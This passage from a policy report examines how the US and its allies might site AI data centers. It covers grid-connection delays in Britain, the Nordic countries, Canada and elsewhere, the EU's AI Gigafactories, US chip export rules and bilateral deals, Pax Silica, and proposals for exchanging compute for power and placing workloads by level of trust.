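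A long wait for power can lead a company to withdraw, as Microsoft did in October 2026 from a planned site at Loughton, northeast of London. The cloud company Nscale was to build the site with 90 MW of power and open it in 2027. The local network operator then said that enough power would not be available until the early 2030s, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*.

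The UK's previous government created AI Growth Zones, which offer cheaper electricity, faster planning decisions and earlier grid connections. The zone in Lanarkshire, Scotland, has attracted promises of £8.2 billion in private investment. techUK's *Lanarkshire announced as next AI Growth Zone* says the developer, DataVita, plans more than 500 MW of on-site power within four years. In August 2026 DataVita secured £300 million to expand one data center and build another, according to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*. At typical costs, £300 million would pay for about 40 MW of data center buildings, excluding the chips.

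Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) explains the Data Centre Covenant, which the new government published on 28 October. It requires developers of "strategic" sites to pay their share of energy costs, invest in local communities, meet environmental standards, create jobs and provide secure computing for public services. In return, ministers will help them get grid capacity sooner. The government wants 6 GW of AI data centers by 2030, three times the capacity of all the country's data centers today.

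Ofgem has separately proposed that developers pay a refundable deposit of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, which they would lose if they abandoned the project. If all 73 GW stayed in the queue, the deposits would total between £17 billion and £52 billion. Many speculative projects would surely leave and free places in the queue, but real projects would still need new substations and lines.

Ministers are also considering transferring existing connection contracts to strategic sites. This could produce results before 2030, but nobody has explained whether the current holders would have to agree or would receive compensation. Investors may be less willing to pay for a connection that ministers can reassign.

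A site with an existing connection avoids much of this. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and the investment company Brookfield are putting £2.5 billion into a data center at the Drax power station in northern England. EnterpriseAM's *QIA and Brookfield back a GBP 2.5 bn data center* (2026) reports that the first 100 MW could start running in early 2028 through the station's own connection, though an analyst it quotes calls that date ambitious. Even if the data center opens on time, British energy prices will put it at a disadvantage to sites in Norway or Sweden.

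### The Nordic countries

Norway, Sweden and Finland are attractive mainly for their hydropower and wind. Their cool air adds little to a site's value. At Narvik in northern Norway, electricity costs 4 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 10 cents elsewhere in Europe, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway*.

Narvik has cheap power, but building there has been slow. In 2025, OpenAI announced a site there with Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker. Tech.eu's *OpenAI launches first European data centre in Narvik, Norway* (2025) reported plans for 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 and eventually 520 MW. Epoch AI now lists Nscale's Narvik campus as a Microsoft site. Land clearing began by July 2023, but no building was running in July 2026. Epoch AI expects two buildings to reach 92 MW of IT power and 265,000 H100e by the end of the year. That would be more than twice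 the compute per megawatt of Colossus 2, so the forecast seems to depend on very new chips arriving on time.

Transmission will limit how many sites can follow. Much of the cheap power is in the north, far from the largest cities, and new lines take years. Norway's pause on grid reservations shows that even a country rich in hydropower can run short of grid connections. Finland has moved relatively quickly by processing several permits at once, but it also has transmission bottlenecks.

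Allied democracies can offer old industrial sites, which often have strong grid connections. In Sweden, a developer is building a data center on the site of a former paper mill in Borlänge, according to Kritik Bakış's *The Data Centers Have Arrived at the Edge of the Arctic Circle* (2026). Mistral has access to nuclear power at home in France, but the think tank interface reports that the company has committed €1.2 billion to a cluster in Sweden because of the country's cheap, low-carbon electricity.

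### Canada

Quebec and British Columbia have large hydropower systems, and Alberta has gas. But the provinces control electricity, and several ration it:

- Since 2023, Quebec has required government approval for new connections of 5 MW or more.
- In June 2025, Alberta's grid operator limited new large loads to 1,200 MW in total until 2028. Developers had asked for more than 16,000 MW.
- British Columbia decided in late 2025 to offer AI data centers 300 MW every two years through a competition.

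Colossus 2 alone would use more than Alberta's entire allowance of grid power for data centers. Developers in Alberta can build their own gas plants instead, if they can get turbines. In Quebec and British Columbia, data centers compete with homes and other industries for cheap public power, so these provinces have little reason to give a gigawatt to one company.

Canada's federal government can offer money but cannot allocate provincial electricity. In 2024 it announced a C$2 billion computing programme, which would buy less than 40 MW of capacity at Fairwater Atlanta's cost per megawatt. No Canadian AI site is among the world's largest.

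### Germany, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia

Germany's main constraint is its grid, which is so congested that some developers are reportedly moving projects to Belgium.

Japan's main weakness is fuel. It imports nearly all its oil and gas, so the closure of the Strait of Hormuz affected it more than the United States. Japan is much stronger as a supplier of chipmaking machines.

South Korea's difficulty is moving power to the capital. One major transmission line from the east coast was originally due in 2019 and is eight years behind schedule. Renting AI chips costs about 23% more in South Korea than in the other countries Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked, which could make local inference profitable despite the delays.

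India offers foreign data center operators a twenty-year tax holiday if they serve customers worldwide. The tax break could save a 100 MW site more than $500 million, about as much as the site would gain by opening a year earlier. Faster approvals would cost the Indian treasury much less, but long-distance power lines take 30 to 36 months to complete even without disputes over land.

Australia has abundant sun and land, and its government gives regulatory priority to data centers that fund renewable energy and share benefits with local communities. The country's gigawatt-scale projects are still being planned.

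### The EU's AI Gigafactories

On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "AI Gigafactories", large computing sites for companies, universities and public bodies. The Commission expects €10 billion of public money to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Eighteen member states have agreed to join EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, in buying computing time from the sites, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*.

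| | Phase one, EU money per site | Phase two, extra EU money per site | Total for all sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four smaller sites | €100 million | €400 million | €2 billion |
| Up to three larger sites | €200 million | €800 million | €3 billion |

Member states will match the EU's €5 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) notes that only about €1 billion is committed, equal to the EU's share of phase one. At Fouju's price per megawatt, even the full €30 billion would buy only about 840 MW, less than Colossus 2 alone has.

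Bidding was due to close on 12 November, and the Commission expects to choose winners by early 2027. Sites must open within 18 months of signing, so a site whose contract is signed in mid-2027 would have to open by the end of 2028. In phase two, each of the larger sites must have at least four times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful existing "AI factory", according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. If that factory is the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, the minimum would be about 96,000. If those chips were like the ones in Colossus 2's first batch, they would provide about 240,000 H100e, a sixth of Colossus 2's present compute.

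Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the plan will direct money to sites that open much later than commercial ones. The Sines campus in Portugal supports their point. Nscale already runs 33 MW of IT power there for Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus*, which projects 233 MW by the third quarter of 2027. The campus has permits for 1.2 GW, and Nscale (2026) plans to start installing 66,000 more Nvidia chips in late 2027. France offers weaker support, because Fouju, a largely commercial project, will open only months before the first Gigafactories might.

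The Commission argues that Europe needs computing capacity it can govern. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* that the sites will follow EU rules on data protection, safety and ethics. Dünya's *Yapay zekâ gücünün yüzde 75’i ABD’nin elinde Avrupa yüzde 5’in altında* points out that American technology giants can fill a large site by themselves, while European demand is split among many companies. Joint purchasing addresses this weakness, because a guaranteed public customer makes a large site easier to finance.

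The chips will still be American, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them. Europe would therefore control who uses the sites and under what rules, but not the supply of new hardware. That control may be worth paying for when the users are hospitals, researchers and small companies, but the programme is too small and too slow for Europe to catch up in frontier training.

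### Frontier training or inference?

The table shows how long each site would need for a training run of 10^27 operations, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation and all the site's chips:

| Site | Compute (H100e) | Status | Days for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sines, first building | 32,000 | Operating in July 2026 | 457 |
| Mistral's 13,800 chips, at 2.5 H100e each | 34,500 | Financed in March 2026 | 424 |
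| Narvik | 265,000 | Projected for the end of 2026 | 55 |
| Sines, second stage | 472,000 | Projected for the third quarter of 2027 | 31 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | Operating in late 2026 | 10 |

Narvik and the enlarged Sines site could train a very capable model. But Colossus 2 already has at least three times the compute of either, and Epoch AI projects that Stargate New Mexico will have 5.1 million H100 equivalents in 2030. Allied sites could therefore host models somewhat behind the frontier, or contribute to a training run spread over several sites.

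The Nordic countries, France, Portugal and parts of Canada are the best allied candidates for hosting training clusters, because they have large power sources and a training cluster does not need to be near its users. Each would still need a developer willing to commit tens of billions of dollars. In *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, Keynes mentions a figure of roughly €800 billion over three years for Europe to build its own frontier model, and treats the idea as a fantasy.

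Copyright law may also discourage training in some countries. EU law lets developers copy works they can lawfully access for data mining, unless the owner has opted out. Japan is more permissive, while British law has traditionally made a clear exception only for non-commercial research. Moving a cluster does not remove the problem entirely, because the EU expects developers who sell models there to respect owners' opt-outs wherever the models were trained.

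Privacy and data laws can require companies to process health records or government files inside the country, which gives local data centers inference customers that cheaper foreign sites cannot serve. Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India all have many such customers. These countries are better suited to hosting inference at sites of tens or hundreds of megawatts than to competing for the largest training clusters.

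### Buying compute or specialising

An ally can also rent chips abroad. At Fairwater Atlanta's cost per megawatt and 2.2 kilowatts per chip, a modern Nvidia chip costs about $84,000, including its share of the building. Renting one at $10 an hour costs the same after 8,400 hours, or 24% of a four-year life. Leaving aside electricity and staff, renting is therefore cheaper than buying only if the customer would use the chip less than about a quarter of the time. If a long contract halves the price, that threshold rises to about half the time.

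A government with occasional needs should therefore rent, while a busy developer may do better to own chips. A developer can own chips abroad, as Mistral does with its cluster in Sweden. The main argument against both renting and building abroad is that a foreign government or company could cut off access in a crisis.

Some allies may gain more influence by specializing in computing equipment than by hosting data centers. Equipment suppliers earn money wherever companies build data centers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Losing either source would hold back new AI capacity everywhere, while other countries could replace a few hundred megawatts of Dutch or Korean data centers fairly easily.

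The influence that comes from a role in the chip supply chain has limits. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government some say over where they go. Making memory chips also doesn't give a country the computing capacity to run a hospital's AI system during an emergency. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan therefore have good reason to put their chip industries first, while building enough local inference capacity for essential services. Specialising in hosting makes more sense for countries such as Norway, Canada and Portugal, which have power or prepared sites but a smaller role in making chips.

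## Options for engaging allies on energy and siting

Allies that want AI data centers depend on American chips, and American developers may need power and sites abroad if building at home becomes harder. Researchers and governments have proposed several ways to exchange access to chips for power and sites, and the US government has already tried some of them.

| Instrument | Who acts | What is exchanged | Enforcement | Main weakness |
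|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore training | US government | Nothing; the largest training runs stay at home | Chip licences or taxes | Gives allies little reason to cooperate |
| Tiered chip rules | US Commerce Department | Chips for security standards and less Chinese equipment | Chip licences | Offends countries in the lower tiers |
| Bilateral deals | Washington and one host | Chips for investment and fewer ties to China | Refusing the next shipment | Terms differ and can change |
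| Export promotion | Commerce Department and US companies | Official support for packages of US technology | Withdrawing support | May back deals that would happen anyway |
| Coalition of democracies | Allied governments | Faster approvals and joint investment for common standards | Mostly shared interest | Members can break their promises |
| Workload placement | Developers, or governments through licences | Access to models for security at the site | Contracts and inspections | Outsiders cannot easily see which model is running |

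### Keeping frontier training at home

IFP argued for onshore training in about 2024. It said that companies with the largest data centers would capture much of AI's economic value, and that Washington would have less oversight of the most powerful models if developers trained them abroad. American intelligence agencies also have more resources than their foreign counterparts and can respond to attacks on domestic sites.

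IFP feared that American power supply would not keep up. It compared a possible increase of more than 130 GW in global AI power demand by 2030 with forecast growth of only 30 GW in American generation. It suggested that policymakers might reserve new American capacity for training and let inference run abroad.

That forecast now looks too low, since the United States added 53 GW in 2025 alone, including storage. The largest training runs may also need a smaller share of compute than IFP expected. OpenAI's final training runs probably took less than a quarter of its compute in 2025, while IFP expected training and inference to take about half each. A developer could keep those runs in the United States and still place most of its compute abroad.

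The policy is easy to enforce while companies prefer to build in the United States anyway. The drawback is that Washington needs the Netherlands and Japan to keep chipmaking machines out of China, and a policy that offers them nothing makes their cooperation harder to get. In early 2025, both governments were still letting their companies service machines already in Chinese factories, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*.

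### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule aimed to keep frontier training in the United States and a few trusted countries. It divided the rest of the world into three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** 18 close partners could import advanced chips without caps.
- **Tier 2:** Most other countries faced caps and strict checks on buyers. The basic cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027.
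- **Tier 3:** China and other countries under American arms embargoes faced an effective ban.

Companies could exceed a Tier 2 cap if the Commerce Department approved them as trusted operators. Cloud companies seeking this approval had to submit a plan to limit Chinese equipment in their data centers. American hyperscalers had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. The rule also restricted exports of closed frontier models' parameters.

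The first phase of Stargate UAE, at about 250,000 H100e, would have been five times the UAE's basic cap, so it would have needed a trusted operator. The 50% requirement would have mattered less, because a company with a million H100e at home could still have put another million abroad, and most American companies were building mainly at home.

Chip licences would have made the AI Diffusion Rule enforceable, but its country tiers offended countries whose help Washington needed. Rhodium Group points out that the tiers split the EU's internal market by placing France in Tier 1 and Portugal in Tier 2. Fixed caps also become outdated, because a cap that allows one of the world's largest clusters today may allow only a minor one two years later.

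In May 2025, when companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally withdrew it 18 months later, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

### Bilateral deals and new licence rules

The Trump administration replaced the tiers with separate deals, including ones with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In November 2026 it added a deal with Qatar that allows exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). At about $23 million of computing equipment per megawatt, even $20 billion of equipment would fill about 870 MW of capacity, slightly more than Stargate Abilene has.

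Two governments can make such a deal quickly, and Washington can enforce it by refusing the next shipment. But a later administration can change the terms, and every country has reason to hold out for a better deal than its neighbour got. That makes common security standards harder to agree on.

The November 2026 rule on remote access brought back something like country tiers. Non-American buyers in five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, now need licences, as do buyers in the UAE that Washington has not approved in advance. The rule sets no national caps, but the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

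Joining an American partnership does not guarantee better treatment. Singapore and Israel signed a declaration on AI supply chains with Washington on 15 November, and the rule took effect four days later. Singapore is on the list of countries that need licences. Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the rule, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for any that do not already have a different approval.

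### The American AI Exports Program

While licence rules limit where chips can go, President Trump issued Executive Order 14320 to sell more American AI abroad. Under the American AI Exports Program, companies form consortia that offer hardware, data, models, security and applications as one package. American officials present these packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that chosen consortia get faster export reviews, help in dealing with foreign governments and priority referrals for federal financing.

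The program's new name uses "SI" because Trump ordered the government to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*.

Industry groups submitted 78 applications to the US AI Export Program between April and June 2026, three times as many as officials had expected. The officials warned of staff shortages, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 consortia, led by 19 companies. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* notes that selection gives the consortia government support but no export contract. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to seek support for a single deal without offering a full package.

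So far, the program has mainly produced a list of approved sellers. Packages do not have to include electricity, so the buyer still has to find a site and a grid connection. The program therefore does little for a country like Britain, where the grid is the main obstacle.

Carnegie researchers Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the US government should use the program as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. A good test is whether the supported deals get Washington something extra, such as stronger protection against model theft.

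### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, including minerals, energy, chips and data centers. The first signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The European Commission signed for the EU in June. Taiwan takes part without having signed, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*.

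The *Pax Silica Declaration* makes general commitments. Its signatories "seek to build and deploy trusted information networks", including data centers, and intend to cooperate on investment security. The declaration contains no budget, deadline or penalty, and Mondaq concludes that it does not seem to be binding like a treaty.

Ten participants went a little further in the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. They defined the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect and agreed to set up working groups. The five proposed groups cover innovation policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, security hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. None is specifically about electricity or data center siting.

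The known results are small. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), from the little-known outlet Bureaucracy Times, mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and questions how governments will finance them. At Fairwater Atlanta's cost per megawatt, $250 million would pay for less than 7 MW of AI capacity. The Philippines also plans an industrial zone under the Pax Silica name.

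Phillips-Robins and colleagues call Pax Silica a good first step but suspect that Washington may focus mainly on the Gulf for data centers. The list of signatories in San Francisco partly supports this, since it includes Qatar and the UAE but no EU member. In June, Jacob Helberg, who leads the initiative, had described US work with the UAE on AI as "even more meaningful" because of the war, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

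### Carnegie's coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a broader partnership centred on democracies. They propose a loose network instead of a new organisation, with small groups of countries working on different problems:

- **Investment screening:** Many governments review foreign investments for security risks. A mutual fast track would speed up these reviews for AI projects among members such as the United States, the EU, Australia, Canada and Japan.
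- **Supply chains:** Countries with large demand, such as India, Japan and the United States, would guarantee purchases of critical minerals or insure producers against price swings. South Korea could offer cheap financing and technical help.
- **Common standards:** Members would agree on transparency rules and outside testing for major AI developers. They might also recognise each other's safety tests.
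- **Access to chips:** Members would get preferential access in return for meeting shared standards, including standards for data center security. Washington would negotiate these terms with allies, which it did not do for the diffusion rule.

The investment fast track is probably the easiest part to agree on, but it may save little time. In the Carnegie model, saving three months is worth about $178 million to a 100 MW site, but only if the investment review is holding up the project. In Britain or Germany, a company can usually finish the review while it waits for power. Each country would gain more by fixing its own grid queue, which it can do without a coalition.

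Phillips-Robins and colleagues also argue that the United States, its major allies and India together have far more electricity than China. In 2023 China generated about 9,500 TWh, the United States 4,300 TWh and India 1,900 TWh. The combined total is less useful than it looks because developers have to build near the power. Australian solar farms, for example, cannot supply a data center in Ohio. Most allies also take longer than the United States to connect a site.

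Supporters of onshore training could accept much of this proposal, since allies could host inference and experiments while the largest training runs stay in the United States. The two sides disagree about whether allies should host those runs too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that distributing sites among allies makes the network more resilient and spreads out local opposition. The objection is that each additional host adds another legal system and another place from which spies could steal a model. For now, the onshore case is stronger for the largest runs, because the United States still has room for them and the allies have no site of comparable size.

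### Cooperation without Washington

Some allies are also looking for partners other than the United States. France is building its largest AI campus with Emirati money, and the EU plans to buy computing time jointly from its Gigafactories. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has called for middle powers to work together, which could lead to an AI coalition without the United States.

These allies have plenty of money. Norway's sovereign wealth fund alone is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's main fund, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. But both the Fouju campus in France and the EU's AI gigafactories will rely on American chips. The Netherlands could bargain with its lithography machines and South Korea with its memory chips, though a trade dispute over these would hurt both countries too.

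The EU is pursuing both technological sovereignty and international cooperation. It signed the Pax Silica declaration shortly after the Commission adopted a package of sovereignty measures, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents international cooperation as part of the same goal.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues find the allies' doubts about Washington understandable but consider American technology, capital and leadership indispensable. They are right about the chips, but the United States can still be an unreliable supplier. It announced, abandoned and replaced its global chip rules in less than two years, and President Trump has threatened to tax American companies that build abroad. A long-term supply contract with penalties would reassure an ally more than another declaration.

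Washington has its own reasons to hesitate, since most allies are slow to connect new sites to the grid and their authorities could order an American company to hand over data. Washington and an ally could reduce the risk to both by proceeding in stages. For example, once the ally had connected the first 100 MW and passed a security inspection, Washington would guarantee the chips for the next 100 MW.

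### Joint energy measures

Little of the existing cooperation concerns the power that data centers need.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Joint orders for transformers and turbines | Proposal | New factories take years |
| Fuel and nuclear agreements | Exist, but not specifically for AI | Export terminals and reactors are slow to build |
| Cross-border transmission | Lines exist; new ones for data centers are proposals | Neighbours already use the power |
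| Compute in return for power | National schemes exist; an agreement between allies is a proposal | The host gets computing time, not control of the models |

**Joint orders.** Turbine makers hesitate to build factories for demand that may not last. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage production of scarce grid equipment with purchase guarantees, loans or tax incentives. Allies could offer purchase guarantees together. Suppose they promised to buy 10 GW of gas plants if private buyers dropped out. At $2,000 per kilowatt, the guarantee would cover $20 billion of purchases. If private buyers took 80%, the governments would pay $4 billion and own 2 GW of plants, which they could use or resell.

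A joint order helps only if manufacturers expand production. Otherwise the members just move ahead of other customers in the queue. They would also have to decide in advance which members get the first machines, which could be difficult if several have data centers waiting.

**Fuel and nuclear power.** The United States already sells liquefied natural gas to allies such as Japan, but its export terminals were at full capacity when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. New terminals would make allies more secure, but they would also let foreign buyers bid up the price of the gas that American data centers burn. Nuclear agreements matter mostly for the 2030s because new reactors take so long to build.

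**Transmission.** European countries already share power across borders, and France exports electricity to its neighbours. If the 3 GW that Campus AI plans in France ran at full load, it would use about 26 TWh a year, equal to 30% of France's net exports in 2024. France's neighbours would then have to find that electricity elsewhere. New lines could bring in power from farther away, but they take years to build. It is usually easier to build a training cluster near the power plant and connect it by fibre.

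**Compute in return for power.** A host that can offer a fast grid connection could ask for part of the site's compute. Britain's Data Centre Covenant already asks developers for secure computing for public services. The Carnegie model suggests how much a host could demand. Opening a year earlier is worth about 5.5% of a site's value, while 5% of its revenue is worth about 8.5%. The share of output that a developer could give up in return for a year's head start is therefore:

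5% × 5.5 / 8.5 ≈ 3.2%

At a site with 500 MW of IT power and chips like those at Stargate Abilene, 3% would be about 19,000 H100e. That is enough for researchers and public services but not for frontier training. The host could enforce the agreement by releasing grid capacity in stages. It should also negotiate access to current models, because computing time alone would not help much if the developer stopped providing updates.

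### Placing workloads by level of trust

Brookings argues that the question is which work should go to which countries, and under what conditions, and in August 2026 it began a nine-month project to develop a framework for answering it. It counts both training and inference for research as part of frontier development, because both can expose a developer's most valuable models.

Take a developer with 2,000 MW of IT power. It uses 500 MW for frontier training, 500 MW for research inference and 1,000 MW for public inference, roughly in line with OpenAI's split in 2025. Suppose it gives each kind of work to a different country:

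| | Frontier training in the US | Research inference in Finland | Public inference in the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 24 months | About 2–3 years | 22 months before the war; 28–34 with Carnegie's war delays |
| Security | Under American law, but still a target for theft | Unreleased models are subject to another country's laws | Released models are less secret but still valuable |
| Resilience | A loss could delay the next model by months | Most work can move or wait | Within Iran's range |
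| Host influence | None for a foreign government | Could slow research | Could cut off customers at once |

This plan has two serious problems. The Finnish site would regularly receive new copies of unreleased models, so it would need the same protection as the training site. The UAE site would hold half of the developer's compute, so if it failed, the developer would have to stop all training and research to keep serving customers.

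A better plan would move research inference to the United States and divide public inference between Finland and the UAE. Suppose the developer could free up 20% of its other capacity in an emergency by pausing experiments. The UAE share, G, should then be no larger than the capacity it could free up:

G = 0.2 × (2,000 − G), so G ≈ 333 MW

The United States would have 1,000 MW, Finland 667 MW and the UAE 333 MW. This plan is better for security and resilience, and it gives Finland and the UAE less influence over the developer. It may be slower, because the American site would need twice as much power and might face more local opposition. If American grid delays got much worse, a well-protected Finnish site would be the best place for some of the research.

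Governments have few means of enforcing such a plan. The November 2026 rule removed the diffusion rule's control on exporting model parameters, according to Holland & Knight. Washington could still attach conditions to chip licences, but inspectors would need access to the developer's software and records to check compliance.

### Would more building intensify the AI race?

Faster approvals and more power in allied countries could give more compute to developers who are already racing each other. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reply that they want "a shift in relative progress" towards democracies rather than an overall acceleration. They argue that a clear lead for democracies would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, and that governments with most of the compute could more easily agree on rules for it.

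Their reply holds if the supply of chips limits AI growth. A new site in Finland would use chips that would otherwise go elsewhere, and the world's total would hardly change. But their main argument is that power is the limit. If so, connecting sites faster would bring more chips into use sooner and accelerate AI development.

The benefit relative to China is also uncertain. China lacks chips rather than sites, so extra data centers in Europe or Canada would widen the lead over China only if they increased total compute. A shift in location alone would mostly take data centers away from the Gulf or the United States. A larger lead might not make American developers more careful, because they also compete with each other.

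Governments could strengthen Carnegie's case by attaching conditions to their help, such as reserving fast grid connections for sites that accept outside evaluators and agree to follow any future joint limits on training. Common testing and transparency rules would be a useful start, but they would not slow the buildout by themselves.
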